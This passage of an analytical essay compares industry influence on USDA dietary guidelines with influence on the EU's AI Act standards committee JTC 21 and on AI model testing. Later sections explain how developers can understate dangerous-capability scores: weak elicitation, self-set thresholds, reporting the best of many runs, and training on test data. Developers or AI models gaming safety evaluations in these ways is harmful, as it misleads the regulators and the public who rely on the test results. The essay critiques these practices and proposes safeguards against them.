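The list also gives only limited support to the claim that Big Tech dominates JTC 21. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. American companies supplied nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, roughly as many as civil society did. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei had four current employees each.

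The evidence for dominance mostly concerns who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee said about twenty people followed its work and at most five wrote the standards. If that is typical, who those five are matters far more than the overall percentages.

The most reliable figures come from the few national bodies that publish their membership. Industry makes up over half of the French and British mirror committees and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one. Civil society accounts for 4 per cent of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. These committees decide how their countries vote, so their make-up may matter more than JTC 21's.

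### Why outsiders cannot settle it

JTC 21 does not publish its member list. The list is on a platform that requires a personal login, and it shows which national body appointed each expert but not their employer. The questionnaire results are on the same platform. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations in May 2025, and the Commission replied in August that it held no documents containing them.

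CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies behind JTC 21, also restrict what members can say. Under their rules, working documents should stay within the organisations involved. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted a code of conduct under which participants reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full sentence, which the Commission quoted to the Ombudsman, applies only when someone uses information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure if the other person consents. Even so, one non-profit participant believed the rules were so broad that they could not discuss who was on the committee.

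In its January 2025 answers, the Commission gave data protection and copyright as reasons for keeping the lists and minutes closed, and added that anyone interested could register with a national body and ask to take part. Copyright is an odd reason to withhold a list of employers, though it may be a reason to withhold drafts. Data protection is a better reason, but CEN and CENELEC could publish the number of seats each organisation holds while revealing very little about any individual.

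Kraak and Mialon disagree about what the industry ties of the 2020 dietary guidelines committee mean, but both know who the members were, and anyone can look up a member's papers. A similar argument about JTC 21 isn't possible because its members aren't publicly known.

### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

An industry's seats probably matter most when a committee chooses its starting text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a working group often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard is to that policy, the easier it is for the company to comply.

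Committees sometimes start from existing text. By late 2024, more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ones from ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those international standards, and six of the seven worked for companies. This is a little like the Sugar Research Foundation's report, which the dental institute copied into its call for research. The important difference is that everyone on JTC 21 knew where the text came from and could argue about it.

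They did argue about ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An expert who worked on both JTC 21 and SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, said that large American technology companies had pressed hard for the existing international standard to count as meeting this requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the European version.

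Other members objected that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. They also objected that the standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert thought the ISO/IEC definition would have allowed companies to balance profit against human rights. The members eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary.

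The Commission made its own assessment and ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17, because the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in what they meant by risk and in what a management system was for. This is the best evidence that the Commission's oversight works, since officials turned down a text that large companies wanted.

The dispute still delayed the work on quality management by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Some of its interviewees suspected that the companies were stalling. There is no direct evidence of that, and a real disagreement about the meaning of risk would also take time. But delay can benefit a company that loses the argument. The ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported in December 2025 that the Commission had proposed applying the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available. Under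 that proposal, a slow committee could postpone those rules.

### What the Commission checks

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act. They attend meetings and explain what the law requires, but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards, using a checklist that covers, for example, whether a requirement leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce a test. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

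The Commission will use the same checklist when it decides whether to accept the finished standards, and it plans to do the assessment itself. For earlier standards it used Ernst & Young, which has several people on JTC 21. After Corporate Europe Observatory asked about this possible conflict of interest, the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards.

This is a real check, but it catches gaps better than leniency. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the law's requirements. The Act's wording is often loose. For example, a system's remaining risk must be "acceptable". A committee could set a generous threshold for acceptable risk, and if the threshold were clearly written and came with a reproducible test, the Commission might find it difficult to object.

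Rejecting a standard would also leave companies without an agreed way to show that they comply. The Commission could write its own "common specifications" instead, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. It would reconsider if JTC 21's finished standards proved inadequate. After the Commission accepts a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still file a formal objection.

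### Does industry need most of the seats?

The Commission defends the industry's large role by arguing that turning legal duties into technical requirements takes people who know how companies build AI systems, and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. Both points are correct. A standard that developers cannot follow protects nobody, and an academic may not know which tests are practical for a system that a company updates every week.

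However, this is an argument for including industry experts, not for giving them a majority. If the task group's questionnaire, which the Commission cites, is right, people from outside industry already hold more than half of the seats. The February 2025 review also weakens the argument, because the Commission afterwards told the Ombudsman that it had confirmed it had "the necessary expertise" to assess the standards without outside help. Reviewing a draft is easier than writing one, but the exercise suggests that people outside the companies can also judge the work.

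Expertise is an even weaker reason for one company to have people in several delegations. Four Microsoft employees may have different skills, but their knowledge of what Microsoft can do overlaps. The extra seats mainly make the company's opinion look more widely shared.

Some of the necessary expertise isn't technical. Harmonised standards used to cover matters such as whether a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them to show that a product respects fundamental rights, according to the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. Engineers can measure how much more often a hiring system rejects women than men, but they have no special authority to decide how large a difference is tolerable. The ISO/IEC definition of risk is an example of what can go wrong. The expert who sat on both committees said that nobody on SC 42 had challenged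 it until JTC 21 had to fit it to a law.

The Commission made its strongest case when it rejected a proposal from Corporate Europe Observatory. The group wanted JTC 21 to have rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems, and with them much of the committee's technical knowledge. That would be a serious loss, and it's a good reason not to copy the rule in full.

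But Corporate Europe Observatory also asked for the publication of experts' affiliations and consultants' clients, which would not exclude anyone. The Commission's answer to this was much less substantial, saying that somebody would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. The two bodies' members sell standards, and it is hard to see why a list of employers would reduce sales. Compulsory disclosure of clients might drive some consultants away, which would be a loss if they contributed their own knowledge but a benefit if they were there to repeat a client's opinion.

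The makeup of the 2025 dietary committee suggests that experts with industry ties can be at least partly excluded in nutrition, since seven of its 20 members had no such ties in the previous five years. This may be harder in AI because so many of its leading specialists work for developers. Independent experts, most of them academics, led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, while companies commented and attended workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory objected to this process too, because the model providers had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. But the companies supplied their expertise without a vote on the text.

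### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* summarises the complaint, which said that the standards bodies do not have to name the people who work on the standards, that they do not publish the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September and wrote to the Commission the same day with questions and a request to inspect its documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission replied on 12 February 2026.

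In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their preparation closely. In March 2024 the Court held that the public interest required access to finished standards. The Commission accepted both rulings but argued that a standard has no legal effect until the EU's Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling did not cover drafts, agendas and minutes. The Commission added that it would have to refuse requests for these documents because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

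If the Commission is right, people gain a legal right to read a standard only after it is too late to change it. The Commission pointed out that any interested party can comment on a draft during a public enquiry before the final vote. This is a useful safeguard, but it comes after the working groups have settled most of the text, and it does not show who wrote which part.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it oversaw the work but noted that important questions about transparency remained. The court had not decided whether the public should have access to minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

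The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision of 25 November 2026. Anjinho found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions for doing so. The announcement two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), mentions the request for transparency in its title but not the finding.

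The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private standards bodies, so the decision is about how the Commission did its job and is not a ruling on whether industry dominates JTC 21. The Ombudsman also cannot force the Commission to follow the suggestions.

*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reported in October that the Commission had proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs its relationship with the standards bodies. The current regulation requires CEN and CENELEC to report to the Commission each year on how they involve different groups, and the Commission's request for AI standards requires further reports every six months. Neither requirement has led to a public list of who employs the experts, but the Parliament and member states could require one in the new regulation.

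## Which studies and which tests count

A committee with no industry ties can still reach a one-sided conclusion if it reads a one-sided set of studies. Someone can skew the set by picking the question, leaving out certain kinds of research, or setting a standard of proof that the inconvenient studies cannot meet, all without tampering with a study. USDA has written down how it makes these choices. AI developers make similar choices when they test a model, usually with fewer written rules.

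### How USDA reviews the evidence

A team of federal scientists and librarians at USDA prepares the systematic reviews for the dietary advisory committee. USDA (2023) is a long manual that sets out the method, which leaves room for judgement at every stage.

The first stage is choosing the questions. Federal staff propose topics and take public comments, and they usually get more questions than the team has time to answer. They rank the questions by importance to public health, relevance to federal programmes and whether other federal guidance already covers the subject. The team also checks how much research exists and may drop a question with too few studies. This is a sensible way to save time, but a topic nobody has paid to study may never reach the committee. The question of which foods cause tooth decay would have had this problem, because the dental institute lacked a test for it.

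Next, the committee writes a protocol, which sets the rules before anyone looks at the studies. It specifies which people, foods or diets, comparisons and outcomes count. Some rules rarely change. The team accepts only peer-reviewed studies in English, from countries that score high on the United Nations' index of human development, and it generally leaves out studies that survey people at a single moment. The committee sets other rules case by case, including how old a study may be, how long it must last and how many people it must include.

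Librarians then search the databases, and two analysts separately screen the titles, the abstracts and finally the full articles. The team lists the articles it rejected after reading them in full and publishes the list with its reasons.

Two analysts rate the risk of bias in each remaining study with standard tools. They also record who paid for the study, but funding is not part of the rating, so a trial paid for by an egg board can score as well as a publicly funded one. USDA is stricter about reviews, and will not use an outside review in place of its own if industry or a group with an ideological interest paid for it. Treating reviews more strictly is reasonable, because the pooled sponsorship effect in nutrition shrank to almost nothing when Chartres and colleagues left out the counts of literature reviews.

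Finally, the committee agrees on a conclusion and grades the evidence behind it as strong, moderate or limited, or gives no grade. It considers five things:

- whether the studies agree
- how precise their estimates are
- the risk of bias
- how directly the studies address the question
- whether the results apply to Americans

The committee has no formula for combining the five criteria. It grades evidence "strong" when it judges that new research is unlikely to change the conclusion.

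### The questions left out in 2020

For the 2020 edition, the departments fixed a list of eighty questions before they appointed the committee. According to *Take It with a Grain (or More) of Salt*, the list left out red meat, processed foods and the right sodium levels for different groups of people, all of which had caused trouble in 2015. The committee could refine and prioritize only the questions on the list.

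USDA also told the committee not to consider most research published before 2000. A group of nutrition experts protested that this would exclude much of the best evidence on dietary fat and heart disease. More than thirty organisations, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, separately asked for a wider search, pointing out that the 2015 committee had used outside reviews and data for nearly half its questions. USDA then partly retreated, saying the committee would review all original, peer-reviewed research that met its criteria.

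The law-review note describes these limits as a way to control the committee. No document shows that a food company asked for them, and the departments had an innocent explanation. The National Academies had advised them in 2017 to plan topics separately from the evidence review. But that advice included a separate planning group, and the departments did the planning themselves. The date rule probably helped the meat and dairy industries little, since the 2020 edition kept the limit on saturated fat. Leaving out red meat helped the meat industry more, because the committee could not repeat the 2015 committee's advice to eat less of it.

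The protocols were supposed to let outsiders check such decisions. The National Academies' *Evaluating the Process to Develop the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2020-2025* (2022) found that the departments had posted the protocols and their revisions while the committee was working but later took them down. It was unclear when the committee had approved each protocol, and the record of later changes was incomplete. The reviewers could not determine whether those changes had affected which studies the committee used.

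### Cholesterol and the age of the evidence

A rule about dates can also change who paid for the evidence. *Industry Funding and Cholesterol Research* (Barnard and colleagues, 2019) covers 211 articles on eggs and blood cholesterol published since 1950. Industry paid for none of the studies from the 1950s and for 60 per cent of those from 2010 to 2019. Egg sales fell after the American Heart Association advised people in 1968 to eat less cholesterol, and fell further after a *Time* magazine cover story in 1984. According to *The Fifty Year Rehabilitation of the Egg*, the lost sales led the industry to set up the Egg Nutrition Center to promote research.

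A reviewer who accepts only recent studies will get mostly industry-funded ones. The law-review note compares two pooled analyses of dietary cholesterol. Industry had paid for 29 per cent of the studies in the 1992 analysis and 10 of the 12 in the 2013 analysis, which included only studies published after 2003.

It is less obvious that this changed the answer. Barnard's team compared the experiments in which people ate eggs:

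| | Industry-funded | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 59 | 94 |
| Cholesterol rose | 86% | 93% |
| Rise was statistically significant | 34% | 51% |
| Conclusion did not match the result | 49% | 13% |

Cholesterol went up in most experiments, whoever funded them. The big difference between funders is in the last row, which counts studies that found a rise and described it favourably. Faunalytics' *The Impact Of Industry Funding On Egg And Cholesterol Research* gives the example of a trial in which college students ate two extra eggs at breakfast five days a week for 14 weeks. Their LDL cholesterol rose by 15 milligrams per decilitre, which is a lot, but the change was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the eggs had done no harm. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, so the lack of statistical significance did not justify that conclusion.

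USDA's method offers some protection here because its analysts take the numbers from each study rather than relying on its written summary. It offers less protection against many small trials that each fail to reach statistical significance, unless someone pools their results.

Barnard is president of the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which campaigns against animal products and whose researchers did the study. That is a good reason to check how they decided that a conclusion did not match a result, because that decision involves judgement. The growth in industry funding is easier to verify.

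The 2015 edition dropped the advice to eat no more than 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day. The timing is consistent with the theory that egg industry money weakened the limit, but *Eggs and Cardiovascular Disease Risk* attributes the change to the American Heart Association's 2013 finding that there was insufficient evidence that eating less cholesterol lowers LDL. The two explanations overlap, since the association presumably read some of the same industry-funded trials. The 2015 edition also still told people to eat "as little dietary cholesterol as possible", so the egg industry gained less than the headlines suggested.

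### The 2019 red-meat recommendations

In the autumn of 2019 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published advice that adults could keep eating as much red and processed meat as they already did, although most official advice was to eat less. The advice came from NutriRECS, an international group led by the epidemiologist Bradley Johnston. Of its 14 panel members, 11 supported the advice, which the panel called a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence.

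The group's own reviews had found slightly lower risks of disease among people who ate less meat, so it did not dispute the direction of the evidence. Its advice depended on how it graded that evidence. It used GRADE, a common system designed largely with medical treatments in mind. Under GRADE, randomised trials normally start with a high rating, and observational studies, which follow people who choose their own diets, start with a low one. Observational studies can be rated higher if, for example, they find a very large effect, but the effects of meat on any one person are modest. Nobody is going to run a trial that assigns thousands of people to eat meat or beans for twenty years, so most of the evidence on meat and cancer was bound to end up with a low rating. USDA's approach has much in common with GRADE, but its grading table has no rule that observational studies start lower.

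Harvard researchers and a campaign group, the True Health Initiative, attacked the recommendations, and some critics asked the journal to hold them back. They argued that a method suited to evaluating drugs would dismiss most of what is known about diet. Defenders replied that people who eat little meat differ from others in many ways, that researchers cannot adjust for all of them, and that readers deserve to know how uncertain the advice is. Both arguments are good, but low certainty is a weak reason to tell people to carry on as before, because it is equally compatible with telling them to cut down as a precaution.

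Days after publication, *The New York Times* reported that Johnston had been the senior author of a 2016 review that criticised official advice to eat less sugar. The industry-funded International Life Sciences Institute had paid for it. Johnston had not declared this on the disclosure form for the meat papers. The form asked about the previous three years, and Johnston said the money had arrived before then. *JAMA* later reported that leading members of the True Health Initiative had industry ties too. The sugar review matters mainly because it made a similar argument, that low-quality evidence could not support the advice. But GRADE's treatment of observational studies was standard long before 2016, and a group with no industry ties could have applied it and reached the same rating.

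### Choosing the tests for an AI model

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Their safety policies base precautions on the results. Under Anthropic's policy, for instance, test results determine a model's safety level. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, found that no standards existed for the quality of such tests, and several decisions were left to whoever ran them.

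The tester first has to decide what to measure. Meta tested how readily its Llama 3 model complied with harmful requests, but anyone can download the model and cheaply remove its refusals with some extra training. Even if the result was accurate, it was a poor guide to what the model could do for someone who had removed the safeguards.

Testers also decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. A model may fail a task when asked once but succeed after better prompting, further training or the addition of software that lets it use tools. In 2024 Paskov and colleagues found no protocol for how testers should use or record these methods. Low effort benefits a developer because a low score on a danger test makes its model look safer. The resulting error is also harder to correct than random error, because repeating a weak test gives a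 more precise score that is still too low.

Then somebody has to decide how much danger is too much. In 2024 sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and each company could choose its own. As with the red-meat recommendations, two groups could agree on the measurements and still disagree about what to do, because one demands more proof than the other. A company that designs the test, decides how much effort to put into it and sets the threshold can make a reassuring result more likely at each step.

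Last, the developer chooses what to publish. Developers commonly describe a model and its test results in a "model card" or similar safety report. The clearest recent evidence of a gap in such reporting is a single case, METR's 2026 comparison of Anthropic's public and private risk reports, in which the public wording was more reassuring.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-documented dispute over selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website that scores models on popularity rather than safety. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of their contests.

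In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests and 243 models. They found the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The team saw no private tests from academic laboratories.

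To find out how much this could help, the team submitted two identical copies of one of its own models without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Most of the authors work for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say that their experience submitting models prompted the study.

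The site's operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. They added that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025, counting models that handle images, and that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. They estimated that a company which tested 50 variants, with 3,000 votes, would gain only about 11 points, and that this advantage would fade as new votes came in.

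### The best of 27

Simple arithmetic settles part of this argument. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Each one's score is the true value plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The developer publishes only the highest score. On average, that score is too high by

*s* × ∫ *x* · 27 · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)²⁶ d*x* ≈ 2.0 *s*

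Here φ(*x*) is the probability density of an error of size *x* (measured in units of *s*), and Φ(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*. The formula averages over all possible error sizes, weighting each by the chance that one variant has that error while the other 26 have smaller ones. As a rough check, about one normally distributed error in 27 is larger than 1.8 *s*, so the largest of 27 should typically be near that or a bit higher.

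The exaggeration grows quickly at first and then slowly:

| Variants tested | Average overstatement if the developer publishes the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 *s* |
| 5 | 1.16 *s* |
| 10 | 1.54 *s* |
| 27 | 2.00 *s* |
| 50 | 2.25 *s* |

The margins of error on the two identical copies were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95 per cent intervals, *s* is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would score about 22 points too high. That would raise its expected win rate against an equally good model from 50 to 53 per cent. This would be a small difference in quality, but it could move a model several places up a crowded table. LMArena's estimate of 11 points for 50 variants corresponds to an *s* of about 5, which is what more votes would give. So the two sides do not differ much on the effect of luck alone.

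Real variants are not equally good, so their scores are further apart. Singh and colleagues simulated variants of differing quality and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten. Elsewhere in the paper they give a gain of about 50 points from testing 20, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. LMArena objected that they had picked the spread of scores arbitrarily, and added that it is good if testing helps a company find its best model.

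The objection is partly right. If the variants' true quality varies as much as the random error does, the best of 27 will appear 2.8 *s* better than the average variant. Half of that lead is real, so the overstatement falls to 1.4 *s*. But "better" here means more popular with the site's voters. Willison (2025) quotes an April 2025 statement in which the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. If the public downloaded a different version, testing many variants had helped nobody outside Meta.

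Nobody outside the companies and the site knows how the 27 private variants scored, so the actual gain from choosing among them is unknown.

On a danger test, a lower score looks better, so a developer that ran the test 27 times and reported only the lowest score would understate the model's true score by 2.0 *s* on average. Suppose a company's threshold is 50 per cent, its model's true score is 52, and *s* is 2 points. The lowest of just five runs would average 49.7, which is low enough for the model to pass.

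### The most favourable trial

The same calculation applies to a food company that pays for several trials and publishes the one it likes best. In the beef-funded analysis by Sanders and colleagues, beef raised LDL cholesterol by about 2.7 milligrams per decilitre. Suppose that is the true effect and a sponsor runs five trials, each with a random error of 3 milligrams. The most favourable of the five will on average show a change of 2.7 − (1.16 × 3), or a fall of 0.8 milligrams. Every number in the published paper would be correct, and the trial could pass every check for bias.

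A USDA systematic review would not find the other four. USDA excludes unpublished data, and its librarians do not search the registries where researchers list trials they have begun. Analysts consider whether unfavourable studies might be missing, but this is not one of the five elements in the grade, because no widely accepted method can measure the problem reliably.

Some evidence suggests that egg companies do not usually bury unfavourable trials. If they routinely did, few of their published trials would show cholesterol rising, but 86 per cent do. Companies may find it easier to publish a trial and describe the result favourably.

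The food company's advantage would last longer than the AI developer's. Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and the new votes dilute the earlier lucky ones. A published trial's result stays the same, and correcting it requires someone to pay for another trial.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to register the plan before seeing the results. USDA now does this for its reviews. According to USDA's *Protocols*, it has posted every protocol developed since January 2023 and leaves each one online after the review ends. It also dates and explains any changes. The trouble over the 2020 protocols shows why keeping them online matters. An AI developer could likewise register which version of a model it will test, which tests it will run and how many times, how much effort it will put into elicitation, and what result would trigger precautions.

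The main objection is that AI changes too fast. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that a standard written today is unlikely to be good enough a year later, because models gain abilities that nobody planned to test. This is a bigger problem for a fixed standard than for registration, since a developer could add a test at any time as long as it dated the change and kept the old plan.

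Publishing every result would remove the best-of-27 problem almost entirely. If readers could average all 27 scores, the typical error would be only 0.19 *s*. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to ban companies from withdrawing scores and to limit each one to a few private variants at a time, perhaps three. Companies can fairly object, as with evaluators' reports, that the details would help rivals or criminals. But even if a developer disclosed only how many variants or runs it had tried, readers could use the table above to estimate how far to mark down the best score.

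LMArena chose a milder fix. It said it would label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. A company that tested exactly ten would get no label and could still gain about 1.5 *s*. If 2,000 old votes stay in the total, 2,000 new ones will only halve the exaggeration.

The most ambitious remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose the tests. Manheim and colleagues propose an independent board to set standards for AI audits, as other industries have, and Paskov and colleagues proposed a task force of independent researchers within the EU's institutions. An outside body would then decide the test, the level of effort and the threshold, which registration leaves to the developer. But whoever chooses the tests needs to be independent of more than the developer. Two government departments, not the food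 companies, chose the questions for the 2020 dietary committee, and one of those departments has a legal duty to promote American farm products.

All of these remedies face a difficulty that nutrition does not have, because a developer that knows the test can train its model for it, whereas publishing a protocol does not change what eggs do to cholesterol. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, then ran it on a test built from the site's prompts. Its win rate rose from 23.5 per cent with no Arena data to 49.9 per cent when Arena data made up 70 per cent of the mixture, with limited improvement on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that the test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the figures do not show how the model would do with human voters, but they do show how far a score can rise on a familiar test without much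 wider improvement. A developer that knows the questions can also benefit without training on them, by picking whichever variant of its model happens to answer them best. Manheim and colleagues raise this worry about OpenAI's access to FrontierMath.

So the questions have to stay secret while the plan becomes public. An evaluator could publish the method, the number of runs and the threshold in advance, and give a third party a sealed copy of the questions so that nobody could secretly change them later. It would need to write new questions regularly, because each use gives the developer a chance to see them. That is expensive, especially for danger tests, because few people are qualified to write good questions and many of them already work for developers.

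## From expert report to official text

Once the experts have weighed the evidence, other people write the text that school canteens, companies and regulators follow. Influence is easier to see at this stage than in a study or on a committee, because anyone can compare the final wording with the experts' advice or an early draft. Finding out why the wording changed is much harder.

### Meat in 1977 and the pyramid in 1991

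In February 1977 the Senate committee's *Dietary Goals* told Americans to "decrease consumption of meat and increase consumption of poultry and fish". Cattle producers objected, and at a hearing in March the president of their national association, Wray Finney, told the senators that "decrease is a bad word". The December edition told people to eat less animal fat and to "choose meats, poultry, and fish which will reduce saturated fat intake".

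The new sentence was arguably closer to the science of the time, which blamed saturated fat rather than meat itself. It was also harder to follow, since shoppers can see how much meat they are buying but not how much saturated fat. And it let producers sell lean beef as part of the recommended diet. The link between lobbying and text is unusually clear because the producers publicly objected to one piece of advice and the committee then removed it. But the committee also raised its salt limit from about 3 grams a day to 5, so it did not give way only on meat.

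In 1991 USDA was about to publish the Eating Right Pyramid, a drawing with grains at the wide base and meat and dairy near the narrow top, just below fats and sweets. Cattle producers and other groups complained that this position made their products look like foods to avoid, and in April the agriculture secretary, Edward Madigan, withdrew the drawing. Officials said they had not tested it on children or on adults with little schooling. The department spent about $855,000 testing the pyramid against other designs, such as a set of bowls. A year after the withdrawal it published the Food Guide Pyramid, which kept the foods in the same order and still recommended two to three daily servings each of meat and dairy.

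The producers gained very little beyond a year's delay. Newspapers had reported the drawing's withdrawal widely, which probably made it hard for the department to replace it with one that favoured meat.

### The limits refused in 2020

The 2020 advisory committee recommended that added sugars supply less than 6 per cent of calories and that men who drink have at most one drink a day, the existing advice for women. The departments rejected both changes. The final text kept the existing limits of "less than 10 percent of calories per day" for added sugars and two drinks a day for men, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group.

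The departments published their reasons, chiefly that the committee had not found enough new evidence to justify new numbers. This argument has some merit, because the 6 per cent figure came largely from models of how many calories a person has left after eating enough nutritious food, not from trials that compared 6 per cent with 10. But the sugar and alcohol industries had also opposed the lower limits. Honest caution and successful lobbying would both have left the old numbers in place, so the official text doesn't show whether lobbying influenced the decision.

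### The January 2026 edition

The next committee's 20 members spent about two years on their report and presented their findings at seven public meetings. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary before the departments had used the report. *The MAHA Dietary Guidelines III* (Nestle, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Kennedy promised to "toss out the people who were writing the guidelines with conflicts of interest" and said the new panel would have no such conflicts.

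The departments set the committee's report aside and hired nine outside scientists to review the evidence again. HHS's *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* gives the official reasons. HHS's main objection was that the committee had looked at every question through a "health equity lens", taking account of race, ethnicity, culture and income. HHS counted more than 170 uses of the term in the report. It also accused the committee of consistently favouring plant-based diets and of failing to recommend clear limits on highly processed food. HHS argued that the public deserved guidance "free from ideological bias, institutional conflicts, or predetermined conclusions".

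According to a table published by HHS, the departments adopted 14 of the committee's 56 recommendations, adopted 12 in part and rejected 30. Many of the rejected ones were minor, such as research into what to call a food group or advice on evening snacks. The nine most important concerned saturated fat or the balance between plant and animal foods. The departments declined to tell people to eat more beans and less red meat, to replace butter with vegetable oil, or to choose low-fat dairy.

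The new edition changed the advice in several directions:

- **Protein.** Someone eating 2,000 calories a day should have three or four 3-ounce servings, or 9 to 12 ounces. The 2020 edition recommended 5.5 ounces. CSPI describes this as double or more, but the range is really 1.6 to 2.2 times the old amount.
- **Fat.** The limit on saturated fat stays at 10 per cent of calories. The edition also promotes red meat and full-fat dairy, and describes butter and beef tallow as healthy cooking fats. By CSPI's account, a person could eat the recommended servings and still go over the limit.
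- **Added sugar.** The daily limit has gone. The new advice is that no amount is healthy and that a meal should contain no more than 10 grams. Three such meals add up to 30 grams, or 120 calories, which is 6 per cent of a 2,000-calorie diet. That is the limit the departments refused in 2020, though snacks could push the total higher.
- **Alcohol.** People should "consume less alcohol for better overall health". The daily limits and the warning about cancer have gone.

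Beef, dairy and alcohol producers did well out of these changes, and makers of sweets and highly processed food did badly.

### Who wrote the new review

HHS asked the nine reviewers to disclose nutrition-related interests from the previous three years, and it published the answers by name.

| Reviewer | Beef, pork or dairy groups | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ty Beal | None | None |
| Benjamin Bikman | None | HLTH Code, Unicity International |
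| J. Thomas Brenna | National Cattlemen's Beef Association, Texas Beef Council, Global Dairy Platform | General Mills, a Danone subsidiary |
| Michael Goran | None | Two infant formula companies and a supplement company, all ended |
| Donald Layman | National Cattlemen's Beef Association, National Dairy Council | Metabolic Designs (co-owner) |
| Heather Leidy | National Cattlemen's Beef Association, National Pork Board | General Mills, Novo Nordisk, Rivalz |
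| Ameer Taha | Dairy Management Inc., California Dairy Research Foundation, Fonterra | Certo Labs (owner) |
| Jeff Volek | None | Virta Health (co-founder with equity), Simply Good Foods |
| Daisy Zamora | None | None |

Four of the nine therefore had ties to beef, pork or dairy groups, and seven had ties to a company of some kind. Journalists and campaigners reported other totals because they used different criteria. Nestle counted six reviewers with financial ties to companies that had a direct stake in the advice. CSPI counted seven with ties to beef, pork, dairy and "high-protein supplement/food companies", a category that seems to include infant formula makers. Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *New Dietary Guidelines Were Written by Authors With Strong Ties* (2026) also gives a total of at least seven, but its list includes Beal, who advised a United Nations livestock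 project and declared no company ties. *RFK Jr.’s new food guidelines smell a little rotten*, from the left-wing site Daily Kos, repeats a New York Times count of five experts out of ten. The tenth may be Christopher Ramsden, a government scientist whom HHS credits with compiling the data.

The count of four is the most useful for judging the advice on meat and dairy, because those four had ties to the industries that gained from it. Four of nine is not obviously a worse proportion than on the outgoing committee, where U.S. Right to Know rated eight of 20 members as high-risk. But CSPI reports that a single author wrote many of the new reviews, so one person's ties could matter more than on a committee of 20 that has to agree.

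### Defenders and critics

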